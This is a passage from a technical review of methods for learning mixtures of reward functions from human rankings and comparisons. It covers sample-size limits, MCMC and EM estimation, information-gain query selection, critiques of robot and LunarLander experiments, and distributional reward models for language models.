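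### What a realistic sample can show

All the identifiability theorems assume that the developer knows the exact probability of every answer. A real sample gives only estimates of these probabilities, so it may not distinguish two explanations whose predicted probabilities are close.

In the earlier mixture, 60% of responses come from a mode with rewards 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, and 40% come from a mode with the reverse rewards. A developer would need about 120,000 pairwise comparisons, spread evenly over the three pairs, to have a 95% chance of detecting, at the 5% significance level, that no single reward function fits them. About 140 full rankings of the three items would give the same chance. One ranking takes more effort than one comparison, but far less than 800 times as much.

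Cases close to an exception are also hard. If the opposed robot users split 51 to 49 instead of evenly, the fastest run beats the slowest in 50.9% of comparisons. It would take about 40,000 comparisons of those two runs to distinguish this from 50%, and even those wouldn't reveal two modes. But about 30 rankings of the fast, medium and slow runs would show that people aren't indifferent, because the medium run would come in the middle 65% of the time instead of 33%.

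Rankings of four items are enough to identify two modes, but some mixtures are still hard to tell apart. One example starts with the two mixtures that no ranking of A, B and C can separate and adds an item D that every mode values exactly as much as B and C. The frequencies of the rankings now differ, but only slightly. A comes second in 25.9% of rankings under mixture 1 and in 27.4% under mixture 2. Even a developer who knew that one of these two mixtures was correct would need about 4,500 rankings to choose between them with a 5% risk of error either way. That choice would settle whether the developer believes a fifth of the responses come from a mode that likes A least.

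The number of questions needed also depends on how a developer chooses them. Zhao and Xia cite a proof that, for two equally common modes over $n$ items, a developer who picks questions at random needs the answer probabilities for a number of questions that grows with $n^2$. They show that a carefully chosen set whose size grows only with $n$ can be enough, even if the modes have unequal shares.

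Features help much more when they describe people's tastes well. If every banana trajectory had its own reward, two modes would have 701 unknowns, 350 for each mode and one for the mixing coefficient. Using the robot's 13 features reduces this to 25, 12 for each mode and one for the mixing coefficient. Each mode has 12 instead of 13 because one shelf weight can be set to zero. The total stays the same however many trajectories the robot generates.

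## Estimating a mixture of reward functions from rankings

Fitting the weights of a single reward function to rankings is routine because the probability of the recorded rankings has one peak. An algorithm that keeps adjusting the weights to raise this probability will reach it. With a mixture, the probability can have many peaks, and the algorithm may stop at a poor one.

Myers and colleagues therefore keep a probability distribution over all possible mixtures and update it after every ranking. A more common method, expectation-maximisation, improves a single estimate of the mixture step by step, and researchers often run it from several starting points.

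### A distribution over mixtures

The prior is the distribution before any answers arrive. In their experiments, Myers and colleagues give each weight an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. They treat all sets of mixing coefficients that add up to 1 as equally likely, so with two modes, the first mode's share is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A developer who knows the task well could choose a different prior.

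The prior on the weights is also a guess about how consistent people are. If two banana runs differ only in the shelf, the prior puts the typical reward gap between them at about 1.4, so a person would prefer the better one about 80% of the time. Learning that people are much more consistent than that takes enough rankings to outweigh the prior.

Let $\theta$ stand for all the weights and mixing coefficients together. After the rankings $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(n)}$ to the queries $Q^{(1)}, \dots, Q^{(n)}$, the updated distribution, or posterior, is

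$$\Pr(\theta \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; \Pr(\theta)\prod_{t=1}^{n} \Pr\big(x^{(t)} \mid Q^{(t)}, \theta\big)$$

Each factor in the product is the mixture's probability for one ranking. If a new ranking has a probability of 30% under one mixture and 10% under another, observing it triples the first mixture's probability relative to the second's. The system can use earlier answers to choose its next query without distorting the posterior, because the formula already includes those answers.

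The formula gives only relative probabilities, and computing absolute ones would require summing over every possible mixture. Myers and colleagues therefore draw samples with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which starts from some mixture and proposes a small random change. If the changed mixture is more probable, the algorithm moves to it. If the changed mixture is half as probable, the algorithm moves with probability ½ and otherwise stays put. A long enough run, called a chain, spends time in each region in proportion to the region's posterior probability.

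### Why a single chain gets stuck

"Long enough" can be very long, as Myers and colleagues show with an example. Two items have a single feature, with values 50 and −50. One response ranks the first item higher, and another ranks the second higher. The mixture has two equally common modes, each with one weight, $w_1$ and $w_2$.

If one weight is clearly positive and the other clearly negative, each response has a probability of about ½, so the pair has a probability of about ¼. If both weights are 0.1, both modes strongly favor the first item, and the probability of the two responses falls to about 1 in 20,000. The posterior therefore has two main regions, one where $w_1$ is positive and $w_2$ negative, and one where the signs are reversed. A chain can cross between them only by flipping both signs at nearly the same time, which is likely only when both weights are close to zero.

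Myers and colleagues compared one chain of 2,000 steps with 100 chains of 20 steps, keeping only the last state of each short chain. The short chains covered the two regions much more evenly. For the main experiments they ran 100 chains of 200 steps, which gave 100 sampled mixtures.

The two regions in this example describe the same mixture with the names of the modes swapped, so a chain that stayed in one would miss nothing important. Getting stuck is a problem when the regions explain the data differently, such as when one has a fifth of responses coming from people who dislike the top shelf and the other has none. Many short chains are then more likely to find both regions. But if chains rarely cross between regions, the share that end in each depends partly on where they started, so that share may be a poor estimate of the region's probability.

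*Efficient Bayesian Inference for Generalized Bradley-Terry Models* (2010) offers another sampler. It adds auxiliary random variables to the Plackett-Luce model so that the computer can draw new values directly, without proposing values and rejecting some of them. The paper notes that the same method works for mixtures. Its model gives every item its own parameter, so it would need changes for rewards built from features.

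### Expectation-maximisation

Expectation-maximisation (EM) alternates between two steps. The E-step assumes the current mixture is correct and calculates, for each ranking, the probability that it came from each mode. The M-step refits each mode to all the rankings, weighting each ranking by that probability, and updates the mixing coefficients. The observed rankings never become less probable from one round to the next, and the algorithm stops when the changes become negligible.

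Suppose the current guess is the mixture from earlier, in which mode 1 has a 60% share and gives A, B and C rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and mode 2 has a 40% share and gives them 0, 1 and 2. The order A, B, C has probability 0.486 under mode 1 and 0.024 under mode 2. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it came from mode 1 is

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.486}{0.6 \times 0.486 + 0.4 \times 0.024} \approx 0.97$$

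If the response is only that A beats B, the two probabilities are 0.731 and 0.269, and the E-step gives 0.80. A ranking therefore lets the E-step assign a response to a reward function with much more certainty than a comparison does. But records of who answered can make up for short answers. If a developer knows that one person with a single fixed reward function chose A over B on three independent occasions, the probability also rises to 0.97.

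Now suppose that 100 responses arrive as follows:

| Ranking | Responses | Probability of mode 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40 | 0.97 |
| A, C, B | 15 | 0.80 |
| B, A, C | 15 | 0.92 |
| B, C, A | 8 | 0.17 |
| C, A, B | 7 | 0.36 |
| C, B, A | 15 | 0.07 |

Multiplying each count by its probability and adding up gives 69.4, so mode 1's share rises from 60% to about 69%. The refitted rewards for A, B and C are about 2.5, 1.2 and 0 in mode 1, and 0, 0.9 and 1.7 in mode 2. The next round starts from these values. (Three items are too few to identify two modes, so this example shows the arithmetic and wouldn't be a sound study.)

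EM's result depends on the starting guess. If both modes start with the same rewards, every ranking is equally probable under each, so both modes get the same weighted data and the same new rewards. EM never separates them, however many rankings there are. Developers usually start from random values and run EM several times, which is slow.

Nguyen and Zhang (2023), in *Efficient and Accurate Learning of Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, propose a better starting estimate. They turn each ranking into a list of zeros and ones that record which item ranks higher in each pair. They compress these lists to a few dimensions, cluster them with a standard algorithm, and estimate a set of rewards for each cluster from its win rates. They prove that the resulting estimate is accurate under certain conditions.

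The M-step can also be slow when there are many items. Some earlier methods replaced the likelihood with an easier objective, which can give a different answer. Nguyen and Zhang keep the true likelihood and break each ranking into its successive choices. They then build a random walk over the items that tends to move from losers to winners, and estimate the rewards from the time it spends at each item. Their main algorithm needs complete rankings of one fixed list. For the banana robot, where the queries vary and the rewards come from features, the M-step would be an ordinary fit of the feature weights for each mode, with the rankings weighted as above.

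EM returns a single mixture without a measure of its uncertainty. This is often enough for prediction, but a system that chooses which questions to ask also needs an estimate of which other mixtures are still plausible.

### Matching frequencies

Zhao and colleagues use the method of moments, which avoids repeated passes through the data. For two modes and four items, their algorithm counts how often each of 20 events happens. Four of the events are that a given item comes first, 12 are that a given pair comes first and second in that order, and four are particular complete rankings. The algorithm then looks for the mixture that minimizes the sum of squared differences between the predicted and observed frequencies.

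In the paper's example, item 1 comes first in 8 of 20 rankings, so the algorithm looks for parameters under which item 1 comes first about 40% of the time and the other 19 event frequencies also match the data. The identifiability proof needs only 16 of the 20 events, but using all 20 made the estimates more accurate.

After the counting, the remaining work doesn't depend on the number of rankings. In simulations with up to 45,000 rankings, Zhao and colleagues found the method much faster than an EM algorithm, with errors of similar size. They prove that its estimate approaches the true mixture as the data grow, provided no item's chance of being chosen gets arbitrarily close to zero. Nguyen and Zhang object that the construction is rather ad hoc and that nobody has shown how to extend it beyond two modes.

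### Choosing informative questions

People will answer only so many ranking queries, so the choice of trajectories matters. Myers and colleagues choose the query whose answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the mixture the most. This quantity, the information gain, is

$$I(X; \theta \mid Q) = H(X \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H(X \mid Q, \theta)\big]$$

The entropy $H$ measures how unpredictable the answer $X$ is. It is 0 bits when the answer is certain and 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The first term is the answer's unpredictability given the information available now. The second is the unpredictability that would remain if the mixture were known exactly. The difference is large when the system can't predict the answer but the person would give it reliably.

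Suppose there is only one reward function, and the system has two equally probable candidates for it. The table gives the probability, under each candidate, that the person prefers the first of two runs. The last column shows volume removal, an older criterion.

| Question | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Information gain | Volume removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast run or slow run | 95% | 5% | 0.71 bits | 50% |
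| Two nearly identical runs | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Clean run or run that drops fruit | 95% | 95% | 0 | 9.5% |

Only the first question helps, because the person would be guessing on the second and the system can already predict the answer to the third. *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026) uses the same difference of entropies to choose pairs of vibration patterns for a person to compare.

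In a mixture, the second entropy also includes the uncertainty about which mode the response will come from. Suppose we know both reward functions, and we know that half the responses come from people who like speed and half from people who dislike it. We still can't predict whether the next person will prefer the fast run, but asking has an information gain of zero because we would learn nothing about the mixture from the answer.

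The same question is useful for identifying a particular person's mode. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) describes this objective for a model with several user types, as reducing uncertainty about the respondent's type. If one type chooses the fast run 95% of the time and the other 5%, the answer gives 0.71 bits of information about the person's type. A developer should therefore choose questions differently when learning the modes from a crowd than when identifying a new user's mode.

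### Finding a good query in practice

Calculating the information gain exactly would require averaging over every possible mixture and every possible ranking. Six trajectories have only 720 orders, but ten have more than 3.6 million. Myers and colleagues use the 100 sampled mixtures and simulate one ranking $x_i$ from each sample $\theta_i$. They then look for the query that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\log \sum_{j=1}^{N}\Pr(x_i \mid Q, \theta_j) - \log \Pr(x_i \mid Q, \theta_i)\Big]$$

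A query scores well if each simulated ranking is much more probable under the mixture that produced it than under the other sampled mixtures. The answer would then show which of them are plausible. With 100 samples, this estimate of the gain can't exceed about 6.6 bits, although a ranking of six items can carry up to 9.5 bits. *Beyond Labels* (2026) also estimates information gain for ranking queries from posterior samples, but it uses the entropy of each sample's predicted answers instead of a single simulated ranking.

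There are about 2.5 trillion ways to choose six of the 351 banana trajectories, so the system can't score every query. Myers and colleagues instead use simulated annealing, which starts with one set of trajectories and tries replacing one trajectory at a time. It keeps changes that improve the set and sometimes accepts a worse set to avoid settling too early. It accepts worse sets less often as a parameter called the temperature falls. With 10 parallel runs of 30 steps each, the search evaluates about 300 sets and returns the best one it finds, which is probably not the best possible.

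Finding the best sequence of queries is computationally intractable even for a single reward function and pairwise comparisons, so Myers and colleagues choose greedily, always taking the query that looks best now. Even a perfect search for each query wouldn't guarantee the best sequence. Greedy choice achieves at least about 63% of the best possible result when the objective has a suitable form of diminishing returns, meaning that earlier answers never make a later question more useful. Information gain has this property if the developer fixes all the queries in advance, but may lack it when each query depends on earlier answers. One answer may make a previously useless question valuable, and greedy choice doesn't take this into account. The loss can be large in contrived cases, though information gain often works well in practice.

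The developer may also be able to choose whom to ask. Liu and colleagues review methods that choose the annotator and the question together. Most of these methods assume that annotators differ in reliability, not in what they want.

### The problem with volume removal

Volume removal chooses the query whose answer is expected to rule out the most candidates. It multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability that candidate assigned to the observed answer, and measures how much the total falls. If the system predicts an answer with probability $P(x)$, observing that answer removes $1 - P(x)$. A query therefore removes the most on average when all its answers look equally likely, whatever the reason.

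This is why the first two questions in the table get the same score. Six identical trajectories would score even higher, because all 720 orders would be equally likely and any answer would remove 99.9% of the volume. But the person's ranking would be arbitrary, so the system would learn nothing from it. Myers and colleagues attribute volume removal's weak performance in their simulations to this problem.

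Volume removal has the diminishing returns needed to guarantee how well greedy query selection performs. But that guarantee covers only the volume removed, and a query can remove almost all the volume without providing any information about the reward functions.

### How many modes to fit

With all of these methods, the developer must set the number of modes, $M$. Adding a mode never worsens the best achievable fit to the rankings already collected, so the developer needs another way to choose $M$, such as testing how well each mixture predicts rankings it wasn't fitted to. Myers and colleagues suggest trying several values of $M$ and argue that this could reveal the true number.

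Their experiment only partly supports this. They simulated rankings from five modes and fitted mixtures with one, three, five and seven. The five- and seven-mode models predicted new rankings best, but only the single-mode model did significantly worse. A developer could tell from this test that one reward function is too few, but couldn't reliably identify five as the right number. The results do suggest that overestimating $M$ somewhat is fairly harmless for prediction.

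Interpreting the modes as groups of people needs more care. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) gives an example with two datasets. In the first, one rater likes both short and long texts but not medium ones, while in the second, one rater likes short texts and another likes long ones. Models trained on the two datasets behave very differently. An earlier method fits one model per rater, so it requires the number of raters but not a record of who gave which answer. The paper notes that nobody has shown this method to work on large problems.

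A Dirichlet process prior lets the data influence the number of modes. Each new response can join an existing mode, with a probability that grows with the mode's size, or start a new one. The developer still sets a parameter that controls how readily new modes appear. Katupilla (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, tested this on demonstrations from simulated agents on a 10 × 10 grid. With three true reward functions, the method found the right number in every run but often put demonstrations in the wrong group. Its groupings scored between 0.48 and 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement with the true groups and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Katupilla attributes this to agents with different reward functions behaving alike. The prior doesn't require demonstrations, so it could also be combined with a Plackett-Luce likelihood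 for rankings.

Sometimes the developer has reasons to limit the number of reward functions regardless of how many groups exist. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) considers devices such as powered exoskeletons, which need safety validation before people can use them. Each extra reward function adds a control policy to validate. The paper's method fits as many reward functions as the deployer chooses, using labels of "good" or "bad" for short clips of movement.

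One method uses a form of EM that assigns whole users to groups. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) also describes EM with this kind of assignment. Because the method uses all of a person's answers together, each answer can be short. However, the data must record who gave each answer, and the method assumes that each person has only one reward function.

### Small groups and noisy answers

A mode with few responses can easily fit chance patterns. If a 60–40 mixture produces 15 rankings, the smaller mode accounts for only about six. Six rankings of six items contain 30 choices, and the system has to estimate 12 differences in weights from them without knowing which rankings belong to the mode. The prior will therefore strongly influence the result.

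Kim and colleagues try to stabilise small groups with what they call a leak. When refitting a group's reward function, they give full weight to its members and a small weight to everyone else. The leak improved all their measures of user welfare in an ablation, but it could obscure the preferences of a real minority. If the leak were 0.1, the 28 people outside a group of two would together carry more weight than the two members.

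In tests with 30 simulated users who each labelled 50 clips, the method separated users with different preferences better than methods that first estimated each person's preferences and then grouped them. The advantage was small with two groups and large with five. The method also kept most of its advantage in user welfare when Kim and colleagues altered 16% or 28% of the labels, but they haven't yet tested it on real people.

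Noise can also appear as a separate mode. Suppose everyone shares one reward function but 10% of the rankings are random clicks. This is exactly a mixture of two modes, with 90% of the rankings following the shared reward function and 10% following one whose weights are all zero. A method with $M = 2$ would be correct to find both modes, but it would be a mistake to interpret the second as a minority group. Weights near zero can indicate random clicks, although a group of people who don't care would look the same.

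### Swapped labels and ambiguous weights

The numbering of the modes is arbitrary, so averaging samples from the posterior can mix different modes together. Suppose the people who like speed are mode 1 in half the samples and mode 2 in the other half. The average weight on speed is then the same in both modes, and it is zero if the two groups' preferences are equal and opposite. Averaging therefore leaves the developer with a single reward function, even though the mixture was meant to represent several.

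Predictions don't have this problem, because the probability of a ranking is a sum over all the modes and doesn't depend on their order. The information gain doesn't depend on their order either. The developer can recover the separate reward functions by taking the single best-fitting mixture, or by matching the modes across samples before averaging. Zhao and colleagues suggest putting the modes in a fixed order, for example by their shares, but this works badly when two shares are almost equal.

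Rankings determine only the differences between shelf weights, not the weights themselves, and this is true separately for each mode in a mixture. The normal prior keeps the weights from drifting far, but comparing the raw weight on the fruit shelf between two modes can still mislead. The developer should compare differences between shelves instead.

### The burden on the people who rank

The guarantees for mixtures with many modes require longer rankings, and the factorial bound would require queries of ten trajectories for seven modes. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that ranking this many could take people too long. Fatigue also affects the data, but the Plackett-Luce model treats a person's ninth choice as just as careful as the first. If people rush the last few places, the fitted model may represent their carelessness as weak preferences or as a separate mode.

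Myers and colleagues propose, as one remedy, starting from a few demonstrations and refining the result with rankings, as robots that learn a single reward function already do. Another remedy is to ask each person several short questions and keep that person's answers together.

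## What the robot experiments found

Myers and colleagues tested their method on the banana task and on LunarLander, a simple simulator in which a spacecraft must land on a pad. They give good evidence that well-chosen questions save people effort. Their evidence that two reward functions work better than one is weaker than it looks, because both main comparisons unfairly disadvantage the single reward function.

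### The trajectories and the simulated people

For LunarLander, the researchers generated ten reward functions at random, trained a policy on each, and recorded 100 flights from every policy, for a total of 1,000 trajectories. Eight features describe each flight, including the length of its path, how much the craft rotated, and how far from the pad it ended up. The banana task used 351 trajectories of a real Fetch robot, which has a single arm on a mobile base.

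In the main simulations, two people with different reward functions ranked six trajectories in each query, and the system was never told which of them had answered. The researchers drew each person's weights from the same normal distribution that the system used as its prior, so the prior was exactly right.

These simulated people probably disagree more than real people do. Each weight is as likely to be negative as positive, so half of the people in the banana task want the robot to drop fruit.

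### One mode against two

To compare one reward function with two, Myers and colleagues simulated 100 pairs of people, each answering 15 randomly chosen queries. They measured the squared distance between the learned weights and the true weights, summed over both people. The error of the model with two reward functions fell as it received more answers. The single reward function's median error stayed roughly constant, and its mean error rose erratically. The researchers attribute the rise to pairs whose weights were far apart and conclude that a single reward function can't learn from mixed data.

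The measure itself accounts for part of this result. If $\hat\omega$ is the single set of learned weights, its error is

$$\|\omega_1 - \hat\omega\|^2 + \|\omega_2 - \hat\omega\|^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\|\omega_1 - \omega_2\|^2 + 2\,\Big\|\hat\omega - \frac{\omega_1 + \omega_2}{2}\Big\|^2$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $\hat\omega$, so even with unlimited data the error can't fall below half the squared distance between the two people's weights, a limit the two-mode model doesn't have.

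With LunarLander's eight features, the lowest error a single reward function can reach averages 8, and this requires weights exactly halfway between the two people's. If it learned one person's weights perfectly, its error would average 16, the same as for a model that had learned nothing and set every weight to zero.

The error curve can therefore stay flat even when the model learns a lot. When one person gives most of the answers, the best single reward function is close to that person's and predicts most of the rankings well, but this doesn't lower the measured error. The floor doesn't explain why the mean error rose, though. The fitted weights must have moved further from the halfway point, either towards one of the two people or, with so few answers, towards extreme values.

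### How much well-chosen questions save

The tests of query selection are more convincing. With 75 simulated pairs, Myers and colleagues always fitted two modes and changed only how the system chose its queries. They then measured how probable the answers to new random queries were under the fitted mixture.

In LunarLander, choosing queries by information gain reached the same final quality with about 35% less data than random queries and about 60% less than volume removal. On the banana task, it needed about 25% less data than either. Information gain also had clearly lower error in the weights in LunarLander, but the difference on the banana task wasn't significant. The researchers suggest that the small set of banana trajectories, most of which have some features at their highest or lowest values, may have made the task easy to learn.

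The researchers also trained LunarLander policies on the learned reward functions and scored them by the true ones. Across 150 reward functions, two for each pair, queries chosen by information gain led to better policies than random queries (p < 0.05). They didn't try this on the Fetch robot, where trial-and-error training would have been impractical and unsafe. Every policy in this test came from a two-mode model, so the test can't show whether a robot with two learned reward functions performs better than a robot with one.

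### Rankings from real people

In the LunarLander user study, 24 people ranked flights. Each query came with one of two instructions, either to land softly on the pad or to stay in the air as long as possible. One instruction appeared 60% of the time and the other 40%, and the system had no record of which one accompanied each query.

In the banana study, 26 people worked in pairs. The researchers told them there was no correct shelf and had them write down their preferences between the shelves. One member of the pair, picked at random with the same 60–40 odds, then answered each query. Each LunarLander participant and each banana pair gave 40 rankings: 15 for queries chosen by information gain, 15 for random queries, and 10 to test the result.

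In LunarLander, choosing queries by information gain took 9 or 10 queries to match the result of 15 random ones, or about 35% fewer. On the banana task it took about 10% fewer, and the two methods ended with similar results. Over the whole run, learning was significantly faster with information gain in both studies (p < 0.05).

In LunarLander, Myers and colleagues created the two modes themselves, with instructions that conflict almost completely. In the banana study, any disagreement had to come from the participants, and they don't report how many of the 13 pairs wanted different shelves. If both members of a pair prefer the fruit shelf, a second reward function adds little.

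### A weak rival for the mixture

Myers and colleagues also used the real people's rankings to compare a mixture with a single reward function. They fitted a two-mode mixture to the 15 random queries and compared it with a much cruder baseline, which gets its weights by adding up the features of the top trajectory in each ranking and scaling the total to a length of 1.

Each method's score is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the test rankings, so higher is better. A method that treated all 720 orders of six trajectories as equally likely would score −6.58, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

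| | Baseline | Guessing uniformly | Two-mode mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | −8.23 (about 1 in 3,750) | −6.58 (1 in 720) | −5.91 (about 1 in 370) |
| Banana task | −5.21 (about 1 in 180) | −6.58 (1 in 720) | −4.70 (about 1 in 110) |

In LunarLander the mixture beat the baseline by a margin very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0000006). But the baseline also did worse than guessing, which a properly fitted single reward function should seldom do by much. When people's answers conflict, maximum likelihood shrinks the weights towards zero, as it does for the robot users with opposed tastes in speed, and this makes the predictions less confident. The baseline's weights always have a length of 1, so its predictions are equally confident however much the answers conflict.

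The baseline also ignores the five trajectories that didn't come first. If most of the trajectories in a query share some feature, the top-ranked one will probably have it too, and the baseline counts this as a preference for the feature. On the banana task, no feature is ever negative, so the baseline's weights can't be negative. It can therefore never rate the slowest trajectory above an otherwise identical fastest one, even if everyone prefers slow robots.

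The mixture's advantage on the banana task wasn't significant even against this baseline (p = 0.11), though with only 13 pairs, the test could easily have missed a real advantage. Still, this was the only comparison in which the differences between modes came from people's own preferences. In both studies, a one-mode Plackett-Luce model fitted to the same 15 rankings would have been a better baseline.

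### The fairer test, with five modes

In one experiment, the simulation with five true modes, the researchers did fit a real one-mode model and judge it by its predictions. Only that model did significantly worse. They used an artificial set of 1,110 trajectories with three features each. Ten varied widely, 100 varied less, and the remaining 1,000 were nearly alike.

This is the paper's best evidence against the unimodal assumption, although it comes from simulated people whose answers followed a mixture. Each model's queries were also selected separately, by information gain, so the unimodal model may have done worse partly because its queries were less useful.

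Five modes exceed the proven bound for six-item queries, so good predictions are no evidence that the system found the five true reward functions.

The results for three and five modes may be similar because the two smallest of the five modes produced few of the responses. If Myers and colleagues drew the shares of the five modes at random, as in their other simulations, these two would together account for only about 13% of the responses on average. A model that missed both would still predict most rankings well.

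### Do robots behave better with several rewards?

Later research has mostly moved away from rankings by unknown people. The closest successor to the method, *MoPLEx* (2026), fits mixtures of Plackett-Luce models to rankings of language-model answers. But two later projects both found that simulated robots serve people better when they learn several reward functions, which the 2021 experiments did not test.

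Kim and colleagues ran the more recent test, on four simulated walking and running robots. They gave each of 30 simulated users three non-negative weights that added up to 1. For two of the robots, the weights covered steady posture, moving in a consistent direction and keeping to a target speed. All the users therefore liked the same things and differed only in how much they valued each one. This makes the test more demanding than the driving experiment by Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, where the driving styles were direct opposites.

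The researchers learned two, three or five reward functions, trained a policy on each, and gave every user the policy of their group. They scored the resulting movement using each user's own weights. When the labels had no errors, three or five reward functions did better than a single pooled one for all four robots. This held for the average user, the worst-off 30%, and a geometric mean that penalises inequality. Three or five reward functions also did better than a separate one for each user, since 50 or 100 labels per person were too few to fit one well.

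This experiment supports the idea that a few reward functions can serve people better than one. It doesn't test whether a system can learn those functions from anonymous rankings, because the users labelled single clips as good or bad and the system recorded who gave each label.

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) uses pairwise comparisons. Its simulated users differ in which goal they want an agent in a maze to reach, in which of two places they want a robot arm to put a box, or in which of five places they want a household robot to put a bowl. A neural network turns several comparisons by the same person into a short list of numbers, $z$, which the reward function takes as an extra input. The system can therefore represent a continuous range of users without a fixed number of modes.

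For comparison, the researchers fitted an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward function to the same data. It averaged the users' preferences or, where there was a majority, matched its preferences. In the maze, the policy trained on it went to a wrong goal, and the robot arm chose a place for the box at random. Policies that used $z$ succeeded more often on every task, and in the maze they did nearly as well as a policy that was given each user's true goal.

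Some of that advantage comes from having more information about the user. Before acting, the system with $z$ receives a few of the user's answers, while the policy trained on a single reward function receives none. If ten goals are equally popular and the system has no information about the user, a policy that heads for one goal will satisfy only a tenth of users, however many reward functions the system has learned. A mixture has the same problem until the system identifies the user's mode. Poddar and colleagues found that choosing comparisons by information gain halved the number of questions they needed for the same performance.

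Kim and colleagues tested their own version of this method, and it did worse than grouping the users. They argue that a small number of labels leaves $z$ poorly determined. However, they describe the original as designed for language models and adapted it themselves, so their version may differ from the one Poddar and colleagues ran on simulated robots.

### Recording the modes in advance

Other recent projects avoid having to discover the modes. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), researchers learned separate reward functions for aggressive and timid driving in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. They chose these two styles before learning anything, so they didn't have to sort a mixed dataset by style. They collected 79 trajectories and learned only the weights for overtaking and collisions.

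Like the 2021 study, *Learning Personalized Driving Styles via Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats human driving as a weighted mixture of styles. But its training rewards a planned path by comparing it with a recorded path in the desired style, so the developer needs examples of that style.

*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) proposes having people compare two complete robot runs on several named standards, which they can make up themselves. The reward function takes the name of the standard as an input. Someone could prefer one run for speed and the other for care, and the system would store these as two consistent answers. This records one kind of hidden context, the standard behind each answer, but two people who give the same answer on every standard may still disagree about which standard matters most.

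### Does one person switch between modes?

Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, studied ten real people with a driving simulator to look for changes in preference like the timid driver's when in a hurry.

Each query began with a short drive meant to put the person in a certain mood. The person then made two choices in a row about how the car should continue. The model had two reward functions for each person, one per mode, and a rule for how the preceding drive changed the chance of each. In simulations where users had two modes, the method recovered both sets of weights even when the answers were noisy, and it learned a mode faster when the user was in it more often.

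With real people, the two learned reward functions were almost the same. Their average rewards for the same set of drives differed by only 6% to 12%, depending on the person. Participants rated drives based on either reward function above drives based on altered or random weights, so the method had learned something about their tastes. But their ratings didn't depend significantly on the mood that the preceding drive was supposed to create.

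Bıyık calls the evidence on switching inconclusive, partly because the learned weights all represent legal driving, which leaves little room for them to differ. Each participant's model also started from an estimate based on 50 earlier queries, which could have kept the two reward functions close to where they began. He also suspects the simulator wasn't realistic enough to make anyone angry or frustrated.

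## Reward models for language models that allow for disagreement

In the banana task, people ranked several runs at a time from a fixed collection. A chatbot's reward model has to score answers that nobody has judged before, and its training data are mostly single comparisons. The smallest change that allows for disagreement is to keep the same data but have the model output a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one number.

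### A distribution of scores for each answer

Siththaranjan and colleagues named this method distributional preference learning. The range is meant to show how much an answer's worth varies with the hidden context, such as who is judging, rather than uncertainty from too little data. It should therefore stay wide for a disputed answer even with unlimited data.

Siththaranjan and colleagues built two versions. In the mean-and-variance version, the network outputs a mean $\mu(a)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(a)$ for each answer $a$, and the answer's score follows a normal distribution with those values. When a person chooses $a$ over $b$, the loss is

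$$-\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a) - \mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2 + \sigma(b)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. Applied to the fraction, $\Phi$ gives the chance that a score drawn for $a$ is higher than one drawn independently for $b$.

A reward model can learn the spread of an answer's rewards from comparisons, even though they contain no scores, because the spread affects how the answer does against different rivals. An answer that everyone values alike nearly always beats weak rivals and nearly always loses to strong ones, while a disputed answer gets middling results against both. For example, suppose a rival has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. An answer with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 beats it 92% of the time. If the answer's standard deviation is 3, it wins only 63% of the time.

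The categorical version fixes a list of evenly spaced scores $u_1 < \dots < u_n$, and the network gives the probability $p(u_i \mid a)$ of each. The loss is

$$-\log \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} p(u_i \mid a)\, p(u_j \mid b)\, O_{ij}$$

where $O_{ij}$ is 1 if $u_i > u_j$, ½ if they are equal and 0 otherwise. This version can give an answer two separate peaks, one for the people who like it and one for those who don't.

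Both versions can miss disagreement. With the two equally large groups of robot users who have opposite preferences, every comparison splits evenly. The mean-and-variance model then fits the data perfectly with equal means and any standard deviations, so the comparisons give no information about the spread, even though the two groups disagree about everything.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a method related to the categorical version that uses a language model's own probabilities for a set of ratings. The paper reports accuracy 2.9% to 7.4% higher than earlier reward models on standard benchmarks. It also argues that separate peaks in these probabilities let the model capture disagreement between annotators, but a benchmark that tests which answer is better can't confirm this. The spread of the scores may also be misleading, because a tie counts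 for neither side in the paper's formula. Two answers that people choose equally often therefore can't both get the same certain score, and the model has to spread their scores out even if everyone agrees that they are equally good.

### The 2023 test on helpful and harmless answers

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their method on a public dataset of chatbot answer comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. Raters were told to choose the more helpful and honest answer in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. Pooling the two halves turns the instruction into hidden context, since the reward model is trained without it.

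To measure its effect, the researchers used a version of the $r^2$ statistic from regression:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)] + \mathbb{E}[\sigma(a)^2]}$$

The numerator is the variance of the mean score across answers. The second term in the denominator is the average variance within each answer's score distribution, so $r^2$ is the share of the total variance in scores that differences between answers explain.

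| Training data | $r^2$, mean and variance | $r^2$, categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both, pooled | 0.53 | 0.41 |

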